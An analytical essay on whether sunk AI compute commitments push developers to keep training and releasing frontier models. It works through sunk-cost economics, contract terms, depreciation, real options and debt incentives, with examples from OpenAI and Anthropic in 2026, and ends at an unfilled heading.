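# Sunk compute infrastructure as pressure to keep training and deploying frontier models

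## The claim and the terms it depends on

Companies that develop artificial intelligence need compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power that train and run their models. They arrange for much of it years ahead by building data centers, leasing equipment or signing long supply contracts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these investments, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a bet on uncertain returns. One worry is that they make restraint harder, because a company that must pay for its capacity whether or not it uses it may hesitate to postpone training a frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability reached so far), to hold a finished model back from customers, or to stop altogether.

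Set out step by step, the claim runs as follows:

1. A company commits to capacity years before it will use it.
2. The payments fall due whether or not the company uses the capacity.
3. Idle capacity earns nothing, and it ages.
4. Managers therefore want the capacity busy and earning.
5. Training pauses and release delays become rarer or shorter.

The part of the claim leading up to the idle chips is financial, and contracts and accounts can largely settle whether it is true. The lead times are long. For example, Lightsource (2026), a company blog, describes a 20-year lease that OpenAI announced in August 2026 for a campus in Ohio, where the first power should arrive in 2028.

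It is less clear how fast idle capacity loses value. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), St. Amant, who works at Microsoft, expects the price of a given level of machine intelligence to keep falling because competitors undercut one another and new generations of chips follow quickly. Hardware depreciation is a large part of the cost of serving a model. An hour of computing that goes unsold this year is lost, and on this forecast an hour next year will sell for less. But old chips can also improve. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better hardware improves only new capacity, while better software improves all of it. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also observed in *AI #166*, in April 2026, that chips were staying in service indefinitely. A pause of a few weeks probably costs more in lost hours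 than in lost equipment value.

Wanting to keep computing capacity busy can reflect good or bad judgment. Running a chip that is already paid for makes sense whenever the work is worth more than the electricity and other running costs. But managers may also put more into a failing plan because of what they have already put in, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes something close to this among the large cloud companies, where commitment raises confidence and confidence leads to more commitment. The machines keep running in either case, so it is hard to tell from outside which motive is behind the decision.

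Outside pressure affects the first step and the last two. Rivals push a company to reserve capacity early. Afterwards, lenders, shareholders and suppliers want that capacity to earn revenue. In the Ohio case, according to Lightsource, Nvidia will back the lease with up to $105 billion in credit support, which gives the chip supplier a stake in the tenant's ability to pay.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from wanting to keep capacity busy to avoiding pauses. A company can stop training and use the same chips for paying customers. The claim depends heavily on whether it can do so at a good price.

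### Dean Ball's version

The best-known recent statement of the argument concerns releases and comes from Dean Ball, who co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, in a post excerpted by Willison (2026). Ball was objecting after the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The Information reported a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Ball argued that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and that the company recoups a significant part of this in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" for recovering that money.

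This is primarily an argument about the cost of the model, which includes more than the chips that trained it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the development cost of four earlier models, including GPT-4, and found that research and development staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent. By the time a company decides on a release date, it has spent all of that money, and no choice of date will recover it. A delay reduces future revenue, and it would do so even if the company had rented every chip by the hour and owed nothing on any data center.

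Ball argues separately that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve the hundred or so companies that a government allows to use a model. The problem here is the small market, which would remain even if the model were released on time.

Tunguz, an investor, estimates that the average frontier model holds the top position for 41 days. If a rival's next model arrives on a fixed date, releasing a week late shortens that lead by about a sixth. Models still earn income after losing the lead, since by his count those with the most loyal early users keep around 40 percent of them in the fifth month. But margins seem to come under pressure quickly. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports new low-priced models from Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot within eight days in the summer of 2026.

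"Every week" is still too strong. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz judged that the first few weeks of a government review add little delay, because other preparations take that time anyway. The loss also depends on another developer moving ahead. If all developers had to wait equally long, each model would come out later but spend as long at the frontier. Ball also had an interest in the matter. On June 18, a week before the memo, FAI announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) that he would start work at OpenAI in July.

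### Three kinds of work on one pool of chips

Developers usually begin with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data by predicting what comes next. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make successful behavior more likely. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests from customers or the company's own staff.

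All three consist mostly of the same arithmetic on the same types of chip, so they can draw on one pool. Reinforcement learning itself includes a good deal of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. The stages place different demands on the pool. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost, paid once for a model that the developer can then copy freely, and inference as a variable cost that grows with use.

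Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead divides the pool of compute by purpose: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. His worked scenario gives half of the compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to customers. These shares are assumptions and don't come from any company's accounts. Under them, a halt to capability research would free half the chips, and the company would have to find other work for them or leave them idle.

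Redeployment means moving capacity from one use to another. It is easier from training to inference than the reverse, because a large pretraining run needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while much inference can run on smaller groups. Sequoia Capital repeats an industry remark that no one will ever train a frontier model in the same data center twice, because the chips will be out of date by the time the next run starts. If that is even roughly right, owners of large clusters must plan for redeployment whether or not they ever pause.

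### Sunk, fixed and avoidable costs

Suppose a family pays a nonrefundable $900 for a week in a holiday cottage. If they go, they will also pay $80 for cleaning, plus the cost of the heating they use. The day before the trip, the forecast is dreadful.

The $900 is a sunk cost because the family can't get it back whether they travel or stay at home, so it should not affect their choice. The cleaning charge is a fixed cost because it is the same for one night or seven, but it is also avoidable because they don't pay it if they stay at home. Heating is avoidable too, and its cost rises with use. The family should go if a wet week at the cottage is worth more to them than the cost of cleaning and heating.

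Now suppose a neighbor offers $600 for the booking. That part of the rent is no longer sunk, and the family gives up $600 by going on the trip.

Chips follow the same rules. The purchase price, or a payment the company owes under a contract it cannot end, is like the rent. The electricity to run a chip is like the heating, and whatever customers or other companies would pay for the capacity is like the neighbor's offer. People who argue about AI spending often call a cost sunk when they mean that it is large or fixed. A training run planned for next spring may cost a billion dollars, but only the part the company would owe even without the run is sunk.

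### Ways to hold compute

Companies hold compute on very different terms. The table starts with the arrangement that is usually hardest to leave.

| Arrangement | What the company owes if it stops using the capacity | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nothing more for the chips if it paid cash; the loan if it borrowed | Sell the equipment or rent it to others |
| Equipment lease | Every payment to the end of the term, much as with a loan | Sublet, or buy out the lease, if the terms allow |
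| Take-or-pay contract | The minimum payment, whether or not it uses the capacity | Resell if the contract allows, or renegotiate |
| Cancelable contract | Payments during the notice period, sometimes a fee | Give notice |
| On-demand rental | Nothing | Stop renting |

This order is rough, and the details of a contract can change it. A take-or-pay contract brings a monthly bill that an owner who paid cash for its chips doesn't have, and for a business short of money, that bill may create more pressure than ownership would. Owners can also rent out spare capacity. Evans (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's annual meeting that the company would be willing to resell capacity if it had too much, and that xAI was already doing so with Anthropic.

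Evans cautions that if AI in general turns out to need less capacity, everyone will be trying to sell at once. Resale therefore helps a company that pauses alone far more than one that stops because demand has collapsed across the industry.

### Four kinds of restraint

"Slowing down" covers at least four decisions, and each frees different capacity. A company can postpone a training run before it starts and plan other work for the chips. It can also stop a run already under way, which frees chips at short notice and may waste part of the work. Both count here as training pauses, and OpenAI did both in August 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release, while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

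Delaying a release frees little or none of the compute used for training. After the government's request over GPT-5.6, Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to keep working on the next model on the same schedule. The chips that would have served the new model to customers can serve an older one, at a lower price. So a company under pressure to keep its machines busy could accept a long release delay without pausing training.

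These measures affect safety differently. Gan separates the danger of operating the current model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A training pause removes the danger of advancing while it lasts, but the danger of operating continues. He also distinguishes a pause that gives all compute to customers from one that moves the freed research compute into safety work. Both keep every chip in use, but only the first brings in extra revenue.

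The fourth decision is to order less capacity in future. Existing commitments do not forbid this, because money that a company has not yet promised is not sunk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies may cut such investment sharply if revenue disappoints. Ordering less also has a larger effect than a pause that leaves the orders in place, because it removes the growth in compute that would help a developer catch up afterward. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late needs only one eighth of its compute, instead of half, to repeat the research path it would have followed.

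### Evidence for the claim, and the rival explanation

Heavy spending and fast releases at the same company are weak evidence that sunk compute drives the releases, because competition could produce both. Sequoia Capital argues that someone who controlled the only AI company in the world would take their time building data centers. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), everyone in the industry feels they are in a race, and the race between OpenAI and Anthropic matters most. A company in that position would want to avoid delays even if it could return all its chips.

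Competition also makes the commitments harder to meet. Gary Marcus, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that the companies are building more or less the same product, which leads to price wars alongside high operating expenses and thin or negative margins. Thinner margins leave less money for fixed payments. Competition and the commitments can therefore both explain the pressure to keep training and deploying models, and it is more useful to ask how much the commitments add.

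Good evidence would compare companies that face similar rivals and safety problems but hold their compute on different terms. If the claim is right, companies with more unavoidable payments and fewer other uses for the capacity should pause less often or for a shorter time. But the same pattern could appear because a company that never intends to pause has less reason to pay for a contract it can cancel. Changes within one company would help separate these explanations, for instance if its pauses grew shorter after a large take-or-pay contract began. Internal documents in which managers gave the cost of idle capacity as their reason for going ahead would also help.

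The explanations would be easiest to tell apart if all the leading developers paused at once. Their fear of losing ground to one another should then largely disappear, but they would still have to pay for their data centers. If they still pushed to restart early, and no outsider was catching up, these financial commitments would be a much more likely cause.

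## What a delay costs when the compute is already paid for

A company that owes $100 million for computing capacity this month owes it whether or not it trains a model. The textbook objection to the claim about sunk compute is that a payment owed either way cannot be a reason to train. *Sunk Costs, Water Over the Dam, and Other Liquid Parables* (1998), a book chapter on the principle, ranks "bygones should be bygones" among the most powerful lessons of economics.

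People who schedule work on chips apply the same rule. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) models an operator that decides, period by period, which AI models to keep loaded and what to charge for spare capacity. The operator leaves the cost of the chips out of this calculation because it owns or leases them for far longer than one period. It accounts for scarcity with a shadow price, the amount one more chip would add to the value of the whole operation. This price is high when chips are scarce and zero when some are unused, regardless of what the operator paid for them.

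The objection is sound, at least for a company that can pay its bills in either case. But the same pause costs more for a company that has committed to its compute, because it can't cut its bill by handing capacity back.

### The cost of one week

Four quantities are enough to show how much more. Each except the last is an amount per week:

- V is the value of using the capacity for frontier training.
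- U is the value of the best other use of the same capacity, such as serving customers.
- r is the payment for the capacity, which V and U leave out.
- a is the share of r that the company avoids by stopping, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

If the company trains, it ends the week with V − r. If it pauses, it can give the chips other work, which leaves it with U − r. Or it can stop using them, earn nothing and pay only the part of the bill it cannot avoid, which leaves it with −(1 − a)·r.

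Adding r to all three results makes them easier to compare and doesn't change which is best. Training is then worth V, other work is worth U, and stopping is worth a·r, the saving on the bill. A company that pauses will choose the better of the last two, so:

**Cost of a week's pause = V − the larger of U and a·r**

The payment has dropped out, except for the part that stopping avoids. This is what the textbook principle requires.

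If the company can cancel its rental agreement freely, a is 1 and the pause costs V minus the larger of U and r. If the company is fully committed, a is 0 and the pause costs V − U. Commitment therefore adds r − U to the cost of the pause if the payment, r, exceeds the value of other work, U, and adds nothing otherwise.

Suppose that a week of training is worth 160 and the capacity costs 100, in millions of dollars or any other unit.

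| Value of other work (U) | Pause under cancelable rental | Pause with half the payment avoidable | Pause under full commitment | Added by full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 110 | 130 | 70 |
| 90 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In the row where other work is worth 90, the renter cancels and saves 100, so its pause costs 60. The committed company moves its chips to the other work, and its pause costs 70. If other work is worth only 30, the renter still cancels and its cost stays at 60, but the committed company's cost rises to 130.

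Whether the difference matters depends on how much each company expects to gain from pausing. Suppose each values a week of extra safety work and reduced danger at 100. If the other work is worth 90, both companies should pause. If it is worth 30, the renter should still pause, but the committed company, considering only its own costs and benefits, should keep training.

The middle column shows that a right to stop paying part of the bill can be worthless. Avoiding half the bill saves 50, so a company that can earn 90 from other work will never use that right.

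A company that owns its chips outright saves almost none of their cost by pausing. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, assume that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws an average of 7.3 kilowatts during training. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 9 cents an hour for each chip, before cooling. If an hour on the chip is worth $2.50, that is roughly 4 percent of its value. Pausing saves only part of this electricity, because a chip kept ready for work still draws power. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that a median of 51.6 percent of a request's energy goes to keeping the chip ready rather than producing output. Unloading the model and parking the chip saves more, but a parked chip still draws some power.

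### Scarce capacity and surplus capacity

While capacity is scarce, having already committed to pay for compute adds little to the cost of a pause, because the company can rent it to customers or other developers for roughly what it pays itself. The rental price also gives a rough estimate of U, since a company that can rent out its chips has reason to keep using them itself only as long as the last hour of use is worth at least that price.

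In a glut, U falls but the contract payment does not. Even without a glut, a company that has to find users at short notice may get much less than it pays. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training with cheap interruptible chips, reports prices collected from three large cloud companies in June 2026. An H100 averaged $10.08 an hour at the standard rate and $2.87 on the spot market, where the cloud company can take the chip back at any time. A company that paid the standard rate and resold at the spot rate would recover 28 percent of what it paid, close to the worst row of the table. The gap is probably narrower for AI developers with long contracts, because they generally pay far less than standard rates and could offer buyers something more dependable than spot capacity.

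U also depends on how much capacity the company releases. The first few thousand chips may go to customers who are already waiting, and the next hundred thousand may need lower prices to find any users. For a large pause, U should be the average over everything released. (Some of the apparent slack in serving customers is not available either, since operators hold capacity in reserve to answer sudden bursts of requests quickly.)

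The glut result also assumes that the renter's price stays at 100. If the market price fell to 30, a company with a cancelable contract would cancel it, whether or not it paused, and rent again at 30. A later pause would then save it only 30 and cost it 130, the same as for the committed company. The committed company would be 70 a week poorer whether it trained or paused, so the textbook objection applies in full here. Commitment therefore discourages pauses most when the company's own alternatives are poor but its supplier still charges the old price. This can happen because contract prices adjust slowly, the contract forbids resale, or the hardware suits one customer better than others.

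### When other companies slow down too

V stays at 160 in all of these figures. This is a fair simplification for a company that pauses alone, but it is less realistic when other developers also pause, because part of the value of training is staying ahead of them.

Suppose that 50 of the 160 comes from keeping ahead, and that all the leading developers agree to stop training. V falls to 110. But their training chips all become available for other work at once, which might lower U from 90 to 30. The committed company's weekly cost then rises slightly, from 70 to 80, even though it no longer risks falling behind its rivals. If a renter's price stayed at 100, its weekly cost would fall from 60 to 10. With other numbers, the joint pause could also lower the committed company's cost, which falls if V drops by more than U.

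If demand for AI collapsed, V might fall to 60 and U to 30, with the payment still at 100. A renter would then gain 40 a week by stopping and would not need a safety reason to do it. The committed company would lose 30 a week by stopping, so it would keep training, although it would never sign up for the capacity at that price today. Keynes observed in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that when equipment is in surplus and carries heavy costs that do not depend on use, its owner is likely to keep operating at a net loss. Continuing loses less money than stopping here, so it need not be escalation of commitment.

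Easy redeployment can also push in the opposite direction by raising V. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to his paper on risk ceilings, Gan (2026) models a developer that stops capability research once its models reach a final level. If the chips freed at that point can serve customers at once, a month's delay postpones a large increase in service. If the chips suit only training, customers lose much less from the delay. So the flexibility that makes a pause cheaper while it lasts can also make the postponed work more valuable. This effect depends on the research ending, and would be weaker for a developer that moves straight from one training run to the next.

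### Notice periods and getting capacity back

A contract with a notice period falls between free cancellation and full commitment. Suppose the period is 90 days and the company plans a six-week pause. If it gives notice on the first day, it pays for all 42 days of the pause and for another 48 days after training resumes, then loses the capacity in the middle of its new run. So a is 0 for this pause, even though the contract is cancelable.

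A longer pause costs less per week on average. Over 26 weeks, with other work worth 30, the company would use its chips for that work in the first half, at a cost of 130 a week, and would no longer owe the payment in the second half, when the cost would fall to 60 a week. The average would be 95 a week, and a one-year pause would bring it below 80.

But companies rarely know at the start how long a pause will last. When OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, it made going ahead conditional on more evidence that its models were aligned and set no date, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company in that position has to decide whether to give notice before it knows whether doing so will save anything.

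Handing capacity back can also be costly if the company will want it again. If other work is worth 90 a week, a renter that cancels saves 10 a week compared with one that keeps its chips and redeploys them, or 60 over a six-week pause. If replacement capacity then arrives one week late, the company loses training worth 160 and avoids a payment of 100, and this net loss of 60 wipes out the saving. If other work is worth only 30 a week, canceling saves 420 over the pause, and the company would break even if the new chips arrived seven weeks late.

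In a tight market the wait could be long. Newkirk and colleagues report that connecting a large site to the electricity grid takes more than five years in some American regions, and that quoted waits for new gas turbines are four to seven years. These delays apply to building sites, not to renting existing chips, but they limit how quickly suppliers can add capacity for a returning customer. A sensible renter would therefore often keep its chips during a short pause and find other work for them. Its pause would then cost 70, the same as the committed company's.

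### Lost lead and aging hardware

It is clearer to take the value of staying ahead out of V and count it separately, since it depends on what rivals do. The condition of the hardware after the pause can be another separate term. For a pause of n weeks:

**Total cost = n × (V − the larger of U and a·r) + L + H**

L is the value the company loses because rivals gain ground, and H is any further loss in what its hardware can do after the pause. V is now 110 in the example, and the remaining 50 a week belongs in L.

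*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical model of competing developers, shows how L might arise. In it, an AI model loses value at a rate with three parts: a constant rate for wear and upkeep, a part that grows with how fast the frontier moves, and a penalty that applies only to a company behind the leader and increases with the gap. If everyone pauses, the frontier stops and no new gap opens, so only the constant part is left. If only one company pauses, the other two parts still apply, and a large enough gap can reduce the value of its model to nothing.

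L may vary from week to week. Tunguz estimates that the average frontier model stays on top for 41 days, so a six-week pause would last about as long as the whole lead. Leads between countries may be longer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Gan draws on, puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had halted. On those figures, a pause of a few weeks would use up only part of the national lead, and the heavy loss would come only if the pause lasted long enough for the rival to overtake the leader.

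A developer can recover some lost time because its compute keeps growing while it waits. Under Gan's growth assumptions, his equations imply that a developer that did no capability research for the first year, and then gave it the usual half of its compute, would reach the early milestones nearly a year late but finish only about five months behind schedule. Catching up depends on new capacity continuing to arrive, so the orders that make a pause expensive also help the developer recover from it.

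H is easy to overstate. It should include only the loss that the pause causes, and chips age at the same rate whether or not they are training a frontier model. A pause can cause a real loss when it leaves too little time to finish a run. If a cluster has 16 weeks left before newer chips make it uncompetitive for frontier training, a 12-week run still fits after a three-week pause. A six-week pause leaves only ten weeks, so the whole run has to move elsewhere and the cluster spends that time on less valuable work.

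### Does an idle day cost its depreciation?

People often price a delay by dividing the cost of the chips by their expected life. A cluster bought for $1.8 billion and written off evenly over five years loses about $1 million of book value a day, so they say each idle day costs $1 million.

It is usually wrong to count a cluster's depreciation as a cost of pausing rather than training. OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians, defines depreciation as the value an asset loses through wear and tear and through normal obsolescence. Obsolescence continues as the cluster ages and its successors get closer, whether or not the cluster is being used.

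Keynes's concept of user cost fits the decision better. It is the value equipment loses by being used rather than left idle, after allowing for maintenance, so a higher user cost strengthens the case for leaving equipment idle. Keynes expected it to be very low when equipment becomes obsolete very quickly, especially if much of it is fairly new, and both conditions hold for AI chips. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) raises the possibility that extreme heat makes heavily used chips fail sooner. If so, leaving them idle would slightly reduce the cost of a pause, though an hour of use saved for the end of a chip's life will be worth much less than an hour today.

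Chips lose resale value during a delay. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running AI models on discarded hardware, tracked second-hand prices for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026, the V100, released in 2018, had fallen 99.4 percent to $60, and the A100, released in 2020, had fallen 84.2 percent to $1,900. The A100's decline averages about 1.2 percent of its launch price per month, or 1.7 percent over six weeks. A100s lost this value whether they were in use or idle.

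The cost of an idle day is the value of the work the chips would have done. Suppose the cluster could earn $1.5 million a day in rent after paying for power. According to Schreyer, Diewert and Harrison (2005), in *Cost of Capital Services and the National Accounts*, a rental price covers depreciation, a return on the money tied up, and sometimes an allowance for expected changes in the asset's market price. The $1.5 million already includes the $1 million of daily depreciation, so adding the two to get a loss of $2.5 million a day counts the depreciation twice. The same mistake occurs in the formula if V or U measures the value of the lost work and H also includes ordinary depreciation.

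Depreciation alone can be a tolerable estimate of the value of the lost work when nobody knows what the capacity would earn and there is reason to think its earnings would roughly cover its costs. Even then the estimate is too low, because it leaves out the return on capital. The OECD manual calls it a misconception that depreciation reflects the full cost of using an asset. In a compute glut, the estimate can be much too high. If the cluster could earn only $400,000 a day, idling it for a day costs $400,000, and any depreciation above that is a loss the company would have made anyway.

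The argument holds when the company could avoid the loss. A company that has not yet bought its chips avoids six weeks of depreciation by ordering them six weeks later. A company that could sell its chips today but keeps them idle through a pause loses the drop in their resale price, plus the interest it could have earned on the proceeds. Here too, the loss replaces the lost rent rather than adding to it, because a company that sells its chips can no longer rent them out.

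Depreciation may still influence the decision through the accounts. It appears as an expense in the quarter of the pause, when the chips may be idle or earning less. A manager whose bonus depends on that quarter's profit may treat the whole charge as a cost of pausing, even though most of it would have appeared if training had continued.

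## Debt, rivals and the timing of compute commitments

The cost-of-delay formula applies to a company that can pay its bills and whose rivals ignore how much capacity it has. Economists have other theories for companies that don't fit this description, and for the earlier decision whether to order capacity. In several of these theories, past commitments can give a rational company a reason to train now or to wait.

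### The option to wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory of real options in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that could make an investment holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to pay a price and receive an asset. Waiting is valuable if the company can't recover its money once it has invested, doesn't know what the asset will earn, and can postpone the decision while it learns more. Investing uses up the option, so the company should count the option's value as part of the cost.

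Suppose capacity costs a company 100 and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal chances. The company will learn which within a year. If it orders now, its expected gain is 10, because the capacity is worth 110 on average. If it waits, it will order only if the capacity turns out to be worth 180, so it has an even chance of gaining 80, for an expected gain of 40. Ignoring interest, the company does better to wait, even though ordering now would be profitable on average.

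Orders for AI compute are hard to reverse. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and about 80 percent of that is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus.

It is more doubtful that AI companies are free to postpone their orders. Sequoia Capital imagines a lone AI company, which could wait to see how its revenue and its liquid cooling turned out before ordering. Companies with rivals fear that someone else will take the land, power and labor while they wait. In the example, if waiting a year cut the good outcome from 180 to 115, the average gain from waiting would fall to 7.5, and the company should order now.

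The order settles how much capacity the company will have, but not when to train or release a model, and the same reasoning can favor waiting on those decisions. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't take them back. If another six weeks of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, publishing now gives up the chance to decide after seeing the results. A commitment to pay for compute can make waiting more expensive, but it doesn't make that chance less valuable.

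Dixit also showed, in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), that a company that has paid to enter a market may rationally keep operating at a loss for a while, because it would have to pay again to come back. A developer that waited years for grid power at a large training site has this reason to keep operating, while one that rents standard servers by the month has it only when servers are scarce.

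### Ordering compute before demand is known

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the risk of ordering too much to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had asked why a company that expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years didn't buy as much compute as it could. Amodei answered that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so he had to choose Anthropic's compute for 2027 long before he knew its revenue. (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a similar lead time of 12 to 18 months.)

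Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Amodei considered what would happen if he ordered compute costing $1 trillion a year. If revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." He would also go bankrupt if revenue reached $1 trillion a year late, or if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, which would bring it to only $250 billion.

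The trillion-dollar order was hypothetical, and Amodei was explaining why he would not place it. He was milder about buying data centers in general, saying that an error of a couple of years could be "ruinous." He thought things would have to go pretty badly for Anthropic's actual purchases to put the company in financial trouble.

He also described how a bad forecast changes how a company uses its chips. The company chooses its total compute first, and demand then determines how much of it serves customers. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to training, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. If customers instead need only $30 billion worth of the compute, revenue at the same prices falls to $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but it has $70 billion worth of compute for research.

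So in this model, weak demand leads to more training, at least until the money runs out. Pausing training when demand is weak would save very little, because customers don't want the chips it frees.

### Capacity as a message to rivals

A company may want its commitments to be irreversible. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Michael Spence argued that an established company might hold spare capacity to deter newcomers, who will stay away if they expect it to expand output and cut prices. Dixit replied in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) that newcomers have to believe the threat, and won't if the company would rather leave the capacity idle. But sunk capacity lowers the cost of each further unit of output, so the company may prefer to use it.

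Suppose two developers sell AI services, and the price of a unit is $100 minus $1 for every unit they sell between them. Each unit requires $30 of capacity and $10 of electricity and other running costs. If both decide how much to sell at the same time, each sells 20 units at $60 and makes a profit of $400.

Now suppose one developer first commits to enough capacity for 30 units. Selling the last unit adds about $25 to its revenue, more than the $10 it would save by not selling it. Its rival can therefore count on it to sell all 30, and does best by selling only 15. At the resulting price of $55, the committed developer earns $450 and its rival earns $225.

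If the first developer could return capacity and recover the $30, it would no longer want to sell that last unit. If its rival sold 15, it would cut its own sales to 22.5. The rival would foresee this and have no reason to limit itself to 15. On this theory, a developer deliberately gives up the freedom to cut back, and a contract with an easy exit would deter rivals less.

The AI industry has some of the features the theory assumes. Developers often announce their compute deals, so rivals can see them. Amodei told Patel that he expected perhaps three or four main companies, and he described their competition with the Cournot model, in which companies choose quantities, as in this example. But the rival in Dixit's model responds by cutting back, while Sequoia Capital describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as responding to each other's spending by spending more. Sequoia explains this spending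 as partly defensive. If only companies that can survive large write-offs can stay in the race, building too much may be rational even when it deters nobody.

In the theory, output also means sales, which needn't fall during a training pause if the chips serve customers instead. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect committed capacity to stay in use, but a much weaker reason to expect developers to train frontier models on it. It would apply to training if a developer wanted to convince rivals that it would keep improving its models whatever they did.

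### Information, reputation and tight budgets

Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that people can rationally take past spending into account in a wide range of situations.

Past spending can be evidence of how a project is likely to go. If success becomes more likely with each month of effort, a team that has worked for a year has more reason to continue than one that is just starting. But if a project usually succeeds early or not at all, a year without success is a reason to stop. Research into why a model misbehaves could follow either pattern, so having spent a large sum on it is not by itself a reason to continue.

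A developer that abandons a half-built data center may also damage its reputation and get worse terms for the next one, because suppliers prefer customers who finish what they start. This is a reason to honor contracts, which a developer can do while its training is paused.

Past spending also leaves less money for alternatives. A developer that has put most of its funds into one cluster may be unable to afford a different approach, even one it would choose if it still had the money. Continuing is then its best option, though from outside this looks the same as escalation of commitment.

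### What owners gain from a gamble

Debt can create a conflict between a company's owners and its lenders. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out that the owners of an indebted company keep most of the gain if a gamble succeeds, while limited liability leaves much of the loss to the lenders if it fails. Economists call this risk-shifting.

Suppose a developer owes 100, due in a year. If it delays a release to finish its safety work, the company will be worth 105. If it releases the model now, the release is equally likely to succeed, making the company worth 160, or to fail seriously, leaving it worth 20.

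| Choice | Value of the company | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| Release now, and it succeeds | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Release now, and it fails | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Release now, average | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The delay is worth more in total, 105 against 90. But the owners receive only 5 from the delay and an average of 30 from the release, so they prefer to release. If the company owed only 10, they would receive 95 from the delay and 80 from the release, and would prefer to delay. These figures exclude harm to the public. Even the owners of a debt-free company can ignore any harm beyond what the company can pay.

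In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977), Stewart Myers described a different conflict, which economists now call debt overhang. Suppose the company owes 100 and is on course to be worth 90. Safety work costing 8 would raise its value to 105, a gain of 15. The owners would refuse to pay for the work because the first 10 of that gain would go to the lenders, leaving the owners only 5.

Investors would refuse to pay for even a profitable training run if the company's lenders would take most of the gain. Debt overhang can therefore slow frontier training as well as reduce funding for safety work.

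Both theories require a real chance of default. A take-or-pay contract can create one much as a loan does, because the company owes a fixed amount before its owners receive anything. But Anthropic was far from the position in the table when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its owners had a great deal to lose from a failed gamble, because the offering price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Its purchase and lease commitments were smaller, at $900.9 billion (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026), and much of that pays for compute it will receive over many years.

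Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, but they own shares, so the financial motive remains. Risk-shifting is more plausible at a smaller developer with heavy debts, or at a data center company that has borrowed against a single tenant's promise to pay.

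Lenders can foresee the problem, and Jensen and Meckling expected them to charge for it or restrict what the borrower could do. Such terms may also create pressure. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, relaying a Fortune report, describes an agreement that lets Anthropic issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to the chip supplier Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would cost about $1.7 billion more a year on the full amount. A long release delay could reduce revenue enough to trigger the higher rate. A training pause, however, might help Anthropic meet the conditions if it freed chips for paying customers.

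### How long Anthropic's reserves would last

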